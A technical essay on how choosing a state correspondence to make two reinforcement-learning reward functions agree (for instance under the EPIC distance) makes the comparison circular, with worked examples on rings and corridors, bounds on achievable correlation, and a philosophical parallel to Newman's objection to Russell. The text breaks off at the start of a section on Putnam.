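# Circularity when a state correspondence is chosen to make two rewards agree

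## What does it mean to compare rewards defined on different states?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward function assigns the numbers and is the field's usual formal representation of a goal. Researchers often need to compare two reward functions, such as a learned one and the intended one, or those of two agents. If both are defined on the same states of the world, good distance measures exist. If the states differ, someone must first supply a *state correspondence*, a rule for which states of one model match which states of the other. The comparison becomes circular if someone picks the correspondence that makes the two rewards agree and then offers the agreement as evidence that the two goals are the same.

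### Where the mismatch comes from

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and *dynamics*, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

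In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the current state, $R(s,a,s') = r(s)$, so the reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state. The list (3, 1, 0) expresses a goal only if we also know which state each number belongs to, and in two models with different states, the numbers belong to different states.

A single agent can face this problem when its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer among the basic objects, so the old goal is no longer defined. In the paper's simpler worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares,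 then learns that the corridor has five. A person can easily identify the right end of the new corridor, but the agent's old utility function has only four values and doesn't assign one to a fifth square.

Rewards can also be defined on different states when the agents differ. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes skill transfer between robots as a case where the objective may stay the same while the body, sensors, dynamics or control interface changes. Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, studied imitation between an expert and a learner that differ in dynamics, viewpoint or body shape. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that connecting two tasks with different state or action spaces requires a mapping, and that building one requires knowing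 how the tasks are related, not just that they are related.

### Four kinds of correspondence

Suppose an old model has the states cold, mild and hot, with rewards 0, 2 and 1. A new model has the states x, y and z and no rewards yet.

A **function** from new to old assigns each new state exactly one old state. Suppose it sends x and y to mild and z to cold. Each new state then gets the reward of the old state it is sent to, so x and y get 2 and z gets 0. If $\varphi$ is the function and $R$ is a reward on the old states, the resulting reward on the new states is the composition $R \circ \varphi$. The function goes from new to old while the reward is carried from old to new, which can be confusing. A function need not use every old state, and here no new state is sent to hot, so hot plays no part in the new reward.

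A **bijection** is a matching that uses every state on both sides exactly once. If x maps to mild, y to hot and z to cold, the carried reward is (2, 1, 0). A bijection always keeps the same reward values, though their order may change. Of the 27 functions from one of these models to the other, only 6 are bijections. No bijection exists between a corridor of four squares and a corridor of five.

A **coupling** can split a state's weight among several others. If each of the three states on each side has weight 1/3, a coupling is a joint probability distribution over pairs of one new state and one old state, with totals on each side that match those weights. Suppose x and y each put half their weight on mild and half on hot, and z puts all of its weight on cold. The natural carried reward is the expected one, which is 1.5 for x and y and 0 for z. Couplings exist whatever the numbers of states,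 and with equal weights a bijection is a coupling that never splits. The map de Blanc computed for the corridor, using a search based on how well each model predicts the other, splits in a similar way. It sends the middle square of the five to each of the two middle squares of the four with probability of about one half. Strictly, it is a stochastic function rather than a coupling, because no fixed totals constrain it on the old side.

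A **relation** is any set of pairs. If a relation pairs x with both mild and hot, y with hot, and z with cold, then x inherits two rewards, 2 and 1. A relation therefore doesn't always determine a single reward for each state without an added rule. For example, the rule could average the rewards of a state's matches, or accept only relations under which all the matches of a state have equal reward.

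For rewards on transitions, the map applies to both $s$ and $s'$, and the actions need their own matching. The running example below doesn't need an action matching because both of its models have the same three actions.

### When two rewards on the same states are equivalent

Even after a correspondence has put both rewards on the same set of states, requiring them to be numerically equal would be too strict. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

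A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ on states, the potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. Along an endless path the additions telescope. The $\gamma\Phi(s')$ of one step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next after discounting, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ survives, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy from that start gains or loses the same constant. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, accordingly count two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ as equivalent when

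$$R_2 = \lambda R_1 + F_\Phi$$

for some positive number $\lambda$ and some potential $\Phi$, where $F_\Phi$ is the shaping that $\Phi$ adds to each transition. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under every possible dynamics and every starting distribution.

That is much more than producing the same behaviour in one place. In an example from the same paper, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices the difference. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's worst state.

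Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proved a converse, that any other transformation can change which policy is optimal unless one assumes more about the MDP. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies that the potential form is necessary only for transformations that must work without further assumptions about transitions or rewards. For a particular pair of rewards, the converse can fail. For example, suppose a reward is nonzero only when the agent performs one particular action in one particular state, where it has a positive value that depends on the next state. If those values are replaced with any other positive values and the dynamics are held fixed, the ranking of policies still depends only on how often, after discounting, a policy performs that action in that state. The old and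 new rewards therefore rank policies identically under any dynamics, though in general no combination of rescaling and shaping turns one into the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved that such pairs exist and cited them as a weakness of the distance described next.

### The EPIC distance, and what is left of it for state-only rewards

Gleave and colleagues turned this equivalence into a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It takes two steps. The first, canonicalisation, replaces each reward by a standard representative of all its shaped versions:

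$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random draws, with $S$ and $S'$ drawn independently from the same distribution over states. Add shaping to $R$ and the expectation terms remove it again. The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over some chosen spread of transitions, the coverage distribution, and sets

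$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives about 0.71, and perfect anticorrelation gives 1. Positive rescaling doesn't change correlation, so equivalent rewards are at distance 0. For example, two of the gridworld rewards in the EPIC paper are 0.27 apart. They have the same optimal policy when the agent's moves are reliable and different ones when it can slip.

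For state-only rewards nearly all of this machinery cancels. Put $R(s,a,s') = r(s)$, draw states uniformly, and write $m$ for the plain average of the list $r$. The first expectation is $\gamma r(s')$, because $s'$ is now the state that receives the reward. The second is $r(s)$ and the third is $\gamma m$. So

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = r(s) + \gamma r(s') - r(s) - \gamma m = \gamma\,(r(s') - m)$$

The current state has vanished. What remains is the value of the next state, centred and multiplied by $\gamma$, and correlation ignores both the centring and the multiplication. If the coverage distribution also draws $s$ and $s'$ independently and uniformly, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of state values, each state counting once. (Paying for the next state, $R = r(s')$, leads to $r(s') - m$ and the same answer.)

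Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) observed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that shaping needs rewards that depend on the whole transition. If two state-only rewards differ by shaping and rescaling, the term $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cannot vary with $s'$, so the potential is constant. Two state-only rewards on the same states are therefore equivalent exactly when one list of rewards is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For lists that are not constant, this is the same as having a correlation of 1.

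Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs to measure how well various distances tracked regret, the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, against 0.856 for a distance of their own that uses the dynamics. This is a fair reason to prefer another distance for predicting regret, but it makes little difference to circularity, since any of these distances is zero between two identical rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC needs rewards for most conceivable transitions, which real data rarely supply. This isn't a problem when the value of every state is known. An advantage of EPIC here is that it doesn't use the dynamics, so they can serve as a separate constraint on the correspondence.

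### The six-state ring

Suppose two identical rings each have six states. In every state, an agent can move one step clockwise, move one step anticlockwise, or stay, and each action always succeeds. Reward A is defined on the first ring and reward B on the second.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the first ring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, on the second ring | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

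The values 3 and 1 are on neighbouring states in A and on opposite sides of the circle in B. The table numbers both sets of states the same way for convenience, but this already amounts to a correspondence (0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on) that nobody has justified. Under this correspondence, the two lists of rewards have a correlation of 19/22 and an EPIC distance of about 0.26.

On the ring, A and B are different goals, and we can show this without using the numbering. If each agent starts on the state worth 1 and has a discount factor of 0.5, staying there forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2, under either reward. Under A, the state worth 3 is one step away, and an agent that moves there and stays earns 1 + 3 = 4, so it moves. Under B, the same trip takes three steps and earns 1.75, so the agent never leaves. More patient agents (with a discount factor above about 0.58) make the trip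 under both rewards, which makes the difference in behaviour much harder to spot.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Let $\varphi$ send each state of the first ring to a state of the second, so that $B \circ \varphi$ is a reward on the first ring, where A already is. Here are two things one might say about A and B:

- *Some correspondence makes the rewards agree.* There is a $\varphi$ for which $D(A, B \circ \varphi)$ is zero, or close to it.
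- *The rewards agree under a correspondence fixed beforehand.* For one particular $\varphi_0$, settled without looking at the rewards, $D(A, B \circ \varphi_0)$ is zero, or close to it.

The second claim implies the first, but the ring is a counterexample to the converse. Let $\varphi$ swap positions 1 and 3 and leave the other four alone. Then $B \circ \varphi$ is (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which equals A. The distance between the two rewards is therefore zero, even though an impatient agent goes to the state worth 3 under one and goes nowhere under the other.

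The step from the first claim to the second is circular because it assumes that the goals are the same in order to choose the correspondence, then uses agreement under that correspondence to conclude that they are the same. This can look reasonable in practice. Suppose an analyst has two rewards on different states and no correspondence. The analyst reasons that if the goals are the same, the right correspondence must make the rewards agree, and so searches for the one that makes them agree best. When the search succeeds, the analyst calls the result *the* correspondence and reports that the rewards agree under it, so the goals are the same. But the only evidence for the correspondence is this agreement, which exists only relative to the correspondence. The worst case is a *free choice*, in which the analyst can see the rewards and may use any correspondence of the permitted type.

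Working out $\varphi_0$ "beforehand" means working it out without using either reward. A person can do this even after seeing both rewards.

EPIC discards differences of scale and shaping before it compares rewards. This isn't circular because, by a theorem, rescaling and shaping leave the optimal policies unchanged for any rewards and any dynamics, so the justification doesn't depend on whether the two rewards end up looking similar. An arbitrary relabelling of states can't be discarded on the same grounds because it has no such guarantee, as the example of the impatient agents on the ring shows.

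Even permitted transformations can distort a comparison when someone optimises over them carelessly. Gleave and colleagues considered an alternative to EPIC that takes the smallest distance from one reward to any reward equivalent to the other. They note that minimising over equivalents of both rewards at once would give zero for every pair, because both rewards can be scaled towards zero. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) offers a milder case, in which the distance between two MDPs depends on the relative scale of their rewards, and one proposal is to choose the scale at which the MDPs align best. This fits only one number, yet the paper warns of trouble when the best fit lies at an extreme, where one reward is closer to the zero reward than to the other reward. By comparison, there are 720 possible bijections between two six-state rings.

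A matching can reasonably depend on rewards. Bisimulation metrics, which Visús and colleagues survey, match states across MDPs by comparing their rewards and transitions, in order to decide whether knowledge from one task will help with another. *Learn what matters* (2022) describes a method that learns a policy together with the mapping between expert and learner states. Both approaches have an outside check, which is whether the transfer improves performance on the new task. An analyst who fits the matching to the rewards and then treats a low reward distance as evidence that the goals are similar has no such check.

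## How much agreement can a freely chosen correspondence produce?

Someone who can freely choose the correspondence can match states by reward alone, ignoring what the states contain and which ones are neighbours. Each reward function is then just a list of numbers. Whether the two lists can be lined up so that they agree depends mostly on the type of correspondence, and for some types they always can.

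All the rewards below depend only on the state, and none is constant. Perfect agreement means an EPIC distance of 0, so differences of scale and constant shifts don't count. To state the conditions as exact equality, $A = B \circ \varphi$, we assume that the analyst may first multiply B by any positive number and add any constant. With a bijection, only one such adjustment can work, the one that gives the values of A and B the same mean and standard deviation. With looser types of correspondence there can be many, and this extra freedom affects the results.

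### Bijections

Some bijection $\varphi$ makes two rewards $A$ and $B$ agree perfectly if and only if each value occurs on equally many states under both. If $A = B \circ \varphi$, then for any value $v$, $\varphi$ maps the states worth $v$ under $A$ one-to-one onto the states worth $v$ under $B$, so the two counts are equal. Conversely, if the counts are equal for every value, we can construct $\varphi$ by pairing the states worth $v$ under $A$ with those worth $v$ under $B$, in any order, for each $v$.

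"In any order" usually allows several successful bijections. On the six-state ring, both lists contain one 3, one 1 and four 0s. The four 0s can be matched to the four 0s in 4! = 24 ways, so 24 of the 720 bijections, or one in thirty, make A and B identical. Another 96, including the unjustified numbering in the original table, match the two states worth 3 but not the two states worth 1, giving a correlation of 19/22.

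A small change in a reward can break the exact condition. If a learned version of A gave its best state 2.97 instead of 3, no bijection would make it agree perfectly with B. But the best bijections would still reach a correlation above 0.9999, so failing the exact condition does little to rule out a circular match.

### Many-to-one maps and relations

Now let $\varphi$ be any function from A's states to B's states. Perfect agreement is possible exactly when the range of B, the set of values it takes, contains the range of A. This is because $\varphi$ must send each state $x$ to a state where B has the value $A(x)$, and it may send several states to the same one. The number of states that share a value and the sizes of the two models don't matter.

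Rescaling makes this condition very weak for simple goals. Suppose A is a yes/no goal, worth 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, and B is any non-constant reward on any model. B's model then has two states with different rewards, and a function can send A's goal states to the better one and all of A's other states to the worse one. The carried reward takes its higher value exactly on A's goal states, so it is a positive multiple of A plus a constant. A freely chosen function can therefore make a yes/no goal agree perfectly with any non-constant reward, including the opposite of that goal.

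If a goal has three or more values, the spacing between them must also match. The values 0, 1 and 3 cannot fit exactly into a reward that takes only the values 0, 2 and 3, however the analyst rescales them. But if B's model is large and its values lie close together across some interval, the analyst can shrink A to fit inside that interval and match each state to one with the nearest value. The error is then at most half the widest gap between neighboring values in the interval.

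Because such a map may use hardly any of B's states, we could require it to use all of them. Perfect agreement would then require the two rewards to take the same set of values, with each value occurring on at least as many states in A's model as in B's.

A relation that covers both sides treats the two models symmetrically. Every state on each side must have at least one match, and matched states must have equal rewards. Such a relation exists exactly when the two rewards have the same range. If every state of A's model has a partner of equal reward, the range of B contains the range of A, and the reverse containment follows in the same way. Conversely, if the ranges are equal, the set of all pairs with equal reward covers both sides. On the ring, this set has 18 of the 36 possible pairs, 16 of which match one of the four 0s on one side with one of the four 0s on the other. Without the covering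 requirement, the empty relation would pass, since it contains no pair that disagrees. Even with this requirement, any two yes/no goals pass after rescaling, however common one is and however rare the other.

### Couplings

In a coupling, each state has a weight, and full agreement naturally means that all the joint weight falls on pairs of states with equal reward. This is possible exactly when the two rewards have the same distribution, meaning that for every $v$, the states with reward $v$ have the same total weight on both sides. If the distributions match, a coupling can split the weight of each state with reward $v$ among the other side's states with reward $v$, in proportion to their weights. If they differ, some of the weight on one side must be paired with states that have a different reward.

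When the distributions differ, exact agreement is still possible for part of the weight. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (Colonius, 2015) gives the largest probability with which two coupled quantities can be exactly equal, which is the sum, over all values, of the smaller of each value's two probabilities. For example, suppose one corridor has four squares and another has five, each with a reward of 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, and the squares within each corridor are weighted equally. The reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in the first corridor and 1/5 in the second, and 0 with probabilities 3/4 and 4/5. A coupling can therefore match at most 1/5 + 3/4 = 95% of the weight exactly, even though the corridors differ in length.

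If the analyst can also choose the state weights, the two rewards need only one value in common to agree exactly. The analyst can put all the weight in each model on a state with that value, $v$, so the coupling matches only those two states. The correlation is then undefined, because each reward is constant on the states with nonzero weight. For any two non-constant rewards, the analyst can instead get an EPIC distance of 0 by putting half the weight in each model on a higher-reward state and half on a lower-reward one, then matching higher with higher and lower with lower.

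An analyst who chooses the coverage weights to make two rewards agree can lose the guarantee that makes EPIC useful. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but their bound contains a factor $K$. This factor must be large enough that $K$ times the coverage weight of any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If an optimal policy makes a transition to which the analyst gave zero weight, no finite $K$ is large enough, and the bound doesn't limit regret.

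There is another loophole, and this one works even when the weights are fixed. It comes from letting each state inherit the *average* reward of its matches. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the state weights in the two models, $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ the weighted means of the rewards, and $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B. Give each pair the joint weight

$$\pi(x,y) = \mu(x)\,\nu(y)\,\big[1 + \delta\,(A(x)-\bar A)(B(y)-\bar B)\big]$$

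with $\delta$ positive but small enough that no weight is negative. The totals on each side come out right because deviations from a mean average to zero. The average reward that state $x$ inherits is

$$\bar B + \delta\,\sigma_B^2\,(A(x) - \bar A)$$

which is a positive multiple of A plus a constant. So on finite models, *every* pair of non-constant rewards has an EPIC distance of 0 under some coupling.

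On the ring, matching A with its negation, −A, using equal weights and $\delta$ = 9/49, gives the inherited reward (11/49)A − 40/49, which is equivalent to A. The correspondence matches nearly every state on one side with nearly every state on the other, with a slight bias toward agreement. The inherited averages differ by much less than the original rewards do, but correlation depends only on the pattern of the differences, not their size.

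Computing the correlation over matched pairs instead of over averages fixes this problem. In the example above, pairs with very different rewards then count against the match. The remaining results on couplings use this stricter standard. In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) also look for the coupling that makes rewards differ least, but their couplings must reproduce the transition probabilities of both models at every step, which a freely chosen coupling need not do.

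### The best bijection sorts both lists

When the two lists differ, the bijection with the highest correlation matches the best state with the best, the second best with the second best, and so on down to the worst. The analyst can therefore find it without searching through all the bijections, which number more than $10^{18}$ for twenty states.

To prove this, note that reordering a list changes neither its mean nor its standard deviation. The only part of the correlation that depends on $\varphi$ is the sum of products

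$$\sum_x A(x)\,B(\varphi(x))$$

Suppose some bijection is out of order, so that $A(x) > A(x')$ but $B(\varphi(x)) < B(\varphi(x'))$. Swap the two matches. The sum changes by

$$\big(A(x)-A(x')\big)\big(B(\varphi(x'))-B(\varphi(x))\big)$$

which is positive, because both factors are. Any out-of-order bijection can therefore be improved. There are only finitely many bijections, so one of them is the best, and it must be in order. This is the rearrangement inequality. Ties make no difference, since swapping two equal values leaves the sum alone.

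The same rule holds for couplings. In *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals*, Whitt (1976) characterised the joint distributions with the highest and lowest correlation and outlined several proofs, some by rearrangement. Whitt credited Hoeffding (1940) and Fréchet (1951) with introducing these distributions. In Colonius's version, the correlation is highest exactly when the two quantities rise together. This maximum is always above 0, and it equals 1 exactly when one distribution is a positively rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

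For $n$ equally weighted states on each side, "above 0" can be made precise. Sorting always achieves a correlation of at least

$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

Two sorted lists of $n$ values, neither constant, have a correlation of at least $1/(n-1)$. A step is a list that gives one value to the $k$ best states and a lower value to all the others. Every sorted list is a constant plus a sum of steps with non-negative coefficients. Any two steps are positively correlated, and the least correlated pair has one step that singles out the best state and another that singles out the worst. Their correlation is $1/(n-1)$. Adding steps together can't push the correlation lower, because the covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances between their steps, while the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations.

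Agreement is therefore hardest to force between a goal of reaching one special state and a goal of avoiding one special state. With six states, a freely chosen bijection still gives these two rewards a correlation of 0.2, but with a thousand states it gives only about 0.001, so this minimum does not guarantee much agreement in general. Most pairs of rewards can reach a far higher correlation.

### Typical pairs in large models

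With many states, the two sorted lists behave like two smooth distributions of values, and sorting matches equal quantiles. The state that beats 30% of the states in one model goes with the state that beats 30% in the other. If $F$ and $G$ are the distributions, with means $m_F$ and $m_G$ and standard deviations $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_G$, the highest attainable correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,G^{-1}(u)\,du - m_F m_G}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_G}$$

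where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value at quantile $u$. Dukic and Marić (2010), in *On minimum correlation in construction of multivariate distributions*, use this formula, and its counterpart for the lowest correlation, to simulate pairs of quantities with a prescribed correlation.

Suppose A's values follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, while B's are uniform, with every value between 0 and 1 equally common. Take the normal to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write $\phi$ for its density and $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution, so that a state with the normal value $z$ has the uniform value $\Phi(z)$. Integration by parts gives

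$$\int z\,\Phi(z)\,\phi(z)\,dz = \int \phi(z)^2\,dz = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}$$

The uniform distribution has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{12}$. Dividing by it gives $\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3/\pi} \approx 0.977$ and an EPIC distance of about 0.107.

An exponential distribution has many small values and a thinning tail of large ones, so it resembles a uniform distribution much less. With mean 1, its value at quantile $u$ is $-\ln(1-u)$, and

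$$\int_0^1 -u\ln(1-u)\,du = \frac{3}{4}$$

Subtracting the product of the means, 1/2, from the expected product and dividing by the standard deviations, 1 and $1/\sqrt{12}$, gives a correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.866$. The corresponding EPIC distance is about 0.259.

A random bijection usually leaves the rewards about 0.707 apart, the distance for zero correlation. Over all bijections between two $n$-state models, the correlation averages exactly 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With 10,000 states the standard deviation is 0.01, so the distance is almost always within about 0.01 of 0.707. Pairing states in order of reward reduces the distance between a normal and a uniform reward to 0.107, whatever the two goals are. Even an exponential and a uniform reward end up slightly closer than the EPIC paper's two gridworld rewards, which are 0.27 apart.

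The regret bound doesn't justify these numbers either. It compares A with the carried reward $B \circ \varphi$, and both are defined on A's states. An agent that optimised the carried reward in A's model would do reasonably well by A, but this implies nothing about what an agent optimising B would do in B's own model, where the states may be connected quite differently.

### A reward and its own negation

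Suppose six states have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the negated reward gives them 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. If each state with original reward $k$ is matched with the state whose original reward is $5-k$, the matched state's negated reward is $k-5$. This is the first state's original reward minus 5 for every pair, so the EPIC distance is 0.

The two goals are completely opposed. An agent with the original reward heads for the state worth 5, and an agent with the negated reward heads for the state worth 0. The bijection removes this conflict by matching the best state under the original reward with the worst.

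A and −A can be made to agree perfectly exactly when the values of A are symmetric about some centre, so that for every state above the centre there is one equally far below it. By the bijection condition, the values of −A must be a positively rescaled and shifted copy of the values of A. Both lists have the same standard deviation, so the scale factor is 1 and only a shift $b$ remains. The values of A and of $b-A$ are then the same list, which means that the values of A are symmetric about $b/2$. Fissler and Pohle (2023), in *Generalised Covariances and Correlations*, prove more generally that a pair of distributions can attain correlations of both 1 and −1 only if both distributions are symmetric and one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

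Many ordinary rewards are symmetric, including those with uniformly or normally distributed values and any yes/no goal that holds in exactly half the states. For example, if the model has equally many safe and unsafe states, a freely chosen bijection can make "be in a safe state" agree perfectly with "be in an unsafe state".

Reward A on the ring is not symmetric, since it has one very good state and no very bad one. Matching the states of A and −A in order of reward therefore gives a correlation of only 4/11, about 0.36, and an EPIC distance of about 0.56. Other types of correspondence produce much higher agreement between the same two rewards. A many-to-one function can send the state worth 3 to a state worth 0 under −A, the state worth 1 to the state worth −1, and all four states worth 0 to the state worth −3. After adding 3, the carried reward is (3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and its correlation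 with A is 0.953. The coupling with inherited averages, described above, makes the agreement perfect.

### Where "almost any" fails

A freely chosen function into a large and varied model can make almost any two rewards agree, and couplings that carry averages are even less restricted. Bijections, and couplings judged on matched pairs, are more limited. They cannot change how often each value occurs, so they cannot make two rewards agree if their distributions of values are too different.

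A freely chosen correspondence can't make an exponentially distributed reward agree perfectly with its negation. The reward is very high in a few states and near zero in most, while its negation is very low in a few states and near its maximum in most. Sorting therefore matches the reward's few very high states with states whose negated rewards are all nearly the same. Dukic and Marić calculate that the correlation between two exponential variables can't be below $1 - \pi^2/6 \approx -0.645$. Negating one of them turns this into an upper limit of 0.645, so a free choice of correspondence can't bring the EPIC distance below about 0.42.

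They also tabulate the lowest correlation for the Weibull family, in which a parameter $k$ controls how lopsided the distribution is. The exponential is the case $k = 1$, and smaller $k$ gives a heavier tail. Changing the sign of their figures gives the best match between a reward and its own negation:

| Distribution of the reward's values | Highest correlation with its negation | EPIC distance |
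|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 |
| Weibull, $k = 2$ | 0.947 | 0.16 |
| Exponential (Weibull, $k = 1$) | 0.645 | 0.42 |
| Weibull, $k = 0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.64 |

The ceiling can also be low when neither reward is a negation. Colonius gives an example with two lognormal quantities, whose logarithms are normal. If the logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and $\sigma$, the highest correlation is

$$\frac{e^{\sigma}-1}{\sqrt{(e-1)(e^{\sigma^2}-1)}}$$

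This correlation is 1 when $\sigma = 1$, about 0.67 when $\sigma = 2$ and about 0.16 when $\sigma = 3$, and it goes to 0 as $\sigma$ grows. The best match ranks all the states in the same order under both rewards, yet the EPIC distance for the pair with $\sigma = 3$ would still be about 0.65. That distance may be justified, because an agent will take long odds to reach a state worth vastly more than the rest, so two rewards that rank the states identically can still favor different gambles.

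Yes/no goals have a ceiling too. Suppose one goal holds in a fraction $p$ of the states and another in a larger fraction $q$. The best match puts all of the rarer goal's states inside the commoner goal, which gives a covariance of $p(1-q)$. Dividing by the standard deviations, we get

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

For a goal that holds in 10% of states and one that holds in 50%, the maximum correlation is $\sqrt{1/9} \approx 0.333$, which gives an EPIC distance of about 0.58. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) applies the same limit to extreme temperatures on different continents, where a correlation of 1 requires the two probabilities to be equal. The limit applies only to weight-preserving correspondences, and a many-to-one function can match the same two goals perfectly.

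*Maximal correlation between normal and dichotomous variables* (1986) derives the highest possible correlation between a normal quantity and a yes/no one, and recommends judging an observed correlation against that ceiling instead of against 1. When the yes/no quantity is an even split, the ceiling is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.78 is nearly as high as possible. That would ordinarily indicate a strong relationship, but if someone chose the correspondence to maximise the correlation, it indicates only that the optimisation nearly reached the ceiling.

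Fissler and Pohle divide a positive covariance by the largest covariance that the two distributions allow. This fixes a defect of Pearson correlation, which can be low even when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly. But only that defect stops a freely chosen bijection from always scoring 1 under Pearson correlation. Fissler and Pohle's measure would therefore be less suitable for comparing rewards in this setting, because matching states in order of reward would score 1 for every pair of non-constant rewards. Rank correlation has the same problem whenever neither list contains ties.

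A low ceiling is informative if the right correspondence is a bijection. The sorted distance is the smallest that any bijection can produce, so the true distance must be at least that large, and an analyst can establish this without knowing which bijection is right. If the right correspondence is not a bijection, a low ceiling may reflect only how the two models divide up the world. Suppose a house has ten rooms and the goal is to be in the kitchen. A model with one state per room has the goal true in 10% of its states. A second model splits the kitchen into nine spots and keeps the other nine rooms whole, so the goal is true in 9 of its 18 states. With equal weight on every state in each model, no coupling can bring the correlation above 0.333, although the goal is the same in both. The function that sends all nine spots to the kitchen and each other room to itself makes the agreement perfect.

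## What do older arguments about free mappings show?

Philosophers have argued about freely chosen mappings for almost a century. In three of their arguments, as in the circular comparison of rewards, someone is free to choose a mapping to get a result, and the result then follows almost regardless of the facts. The replies contain early versions of the four constraints that might make a state correspondence trustworthy: dynamics, shared observations, simplicity and independently known matches.

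### Newman on structure

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the parts of the world nobody perceives, but nothing else about them. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves almost nothing to know. He defined two collections, each with a relation on it, as having the same structure if their members can be matched one-to-one so that two members of one collection are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, four people who each know exactly two of the others have the same structure as four dots on a circle with lines joining neighbours, although people and dots are otherwise nothing alike.

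The argument runs as follows:

1. On Russell's view, all our knowledge of the unperceived world has the form "there is some relation under which the world has structure W".
2. Any collection with the right number of members has some relation on it with structure W.
3. So on Russell's view, we know nothing about the unperceived world except how many things it contains.

The second premise is true because we can match four strangers with the four dots in any way and call two strangers related if a line joins their dots. The strangers then have the circular structure, although they have never met. Russell's definition of a relation allows this because a formula that lists the pairs is enough to define one.

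The claim that some correspondence makes two rewards agree has slightly more content than the claim that some relation has the structure Newman discusses. Newman's relation doesn't exist until someone defines it, so it can always have the required structure. Both rewards exist before the analyst chooses a correspondence, and a bijection can't change how often each value occurs. Newman's result would apply in full only if the analyst could also choose reward B's values.

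Newman considered two ways to defend Russell's position. One is to admit only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. But real relations are also easy to find. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and the required structure links a to each of the others and has no other links. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly this structure, and it isn't fictitious.

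The other way is to admit only important relations. Newman answered that we would then have to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect, and they all connect the same things. He added that even with a good test of importance, someone would still have to show that some structures do not come from any important relation.

His own remedy was to drop the claim that we know *only* structure. We must know at least one relation directly, and he suggested "causal proximity", roughly the relation between events that happen next to each other. Saying that the world has structure W under *that* relation is then a substantial claim. Dynamics could serve the same purpose for rewards, because "one action leads from this state to that one" is a definite relation in each model, and nobody defined it to make the rewards match.

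Newman also accepted a different criterion for the related problem of choosing among the many sets of objects that satisfy the abstract laws of physics. Russell could single out one interpretation because only that one involves our own perceptions. Requiring matched states to produce the same observations follows the same idea.

Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928, which readers have usually taken as a concession. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) argues that the published text is missing a "not". Restoring it would change our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge, but the mathematical point holds with or without it.

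### Putnam's permutation

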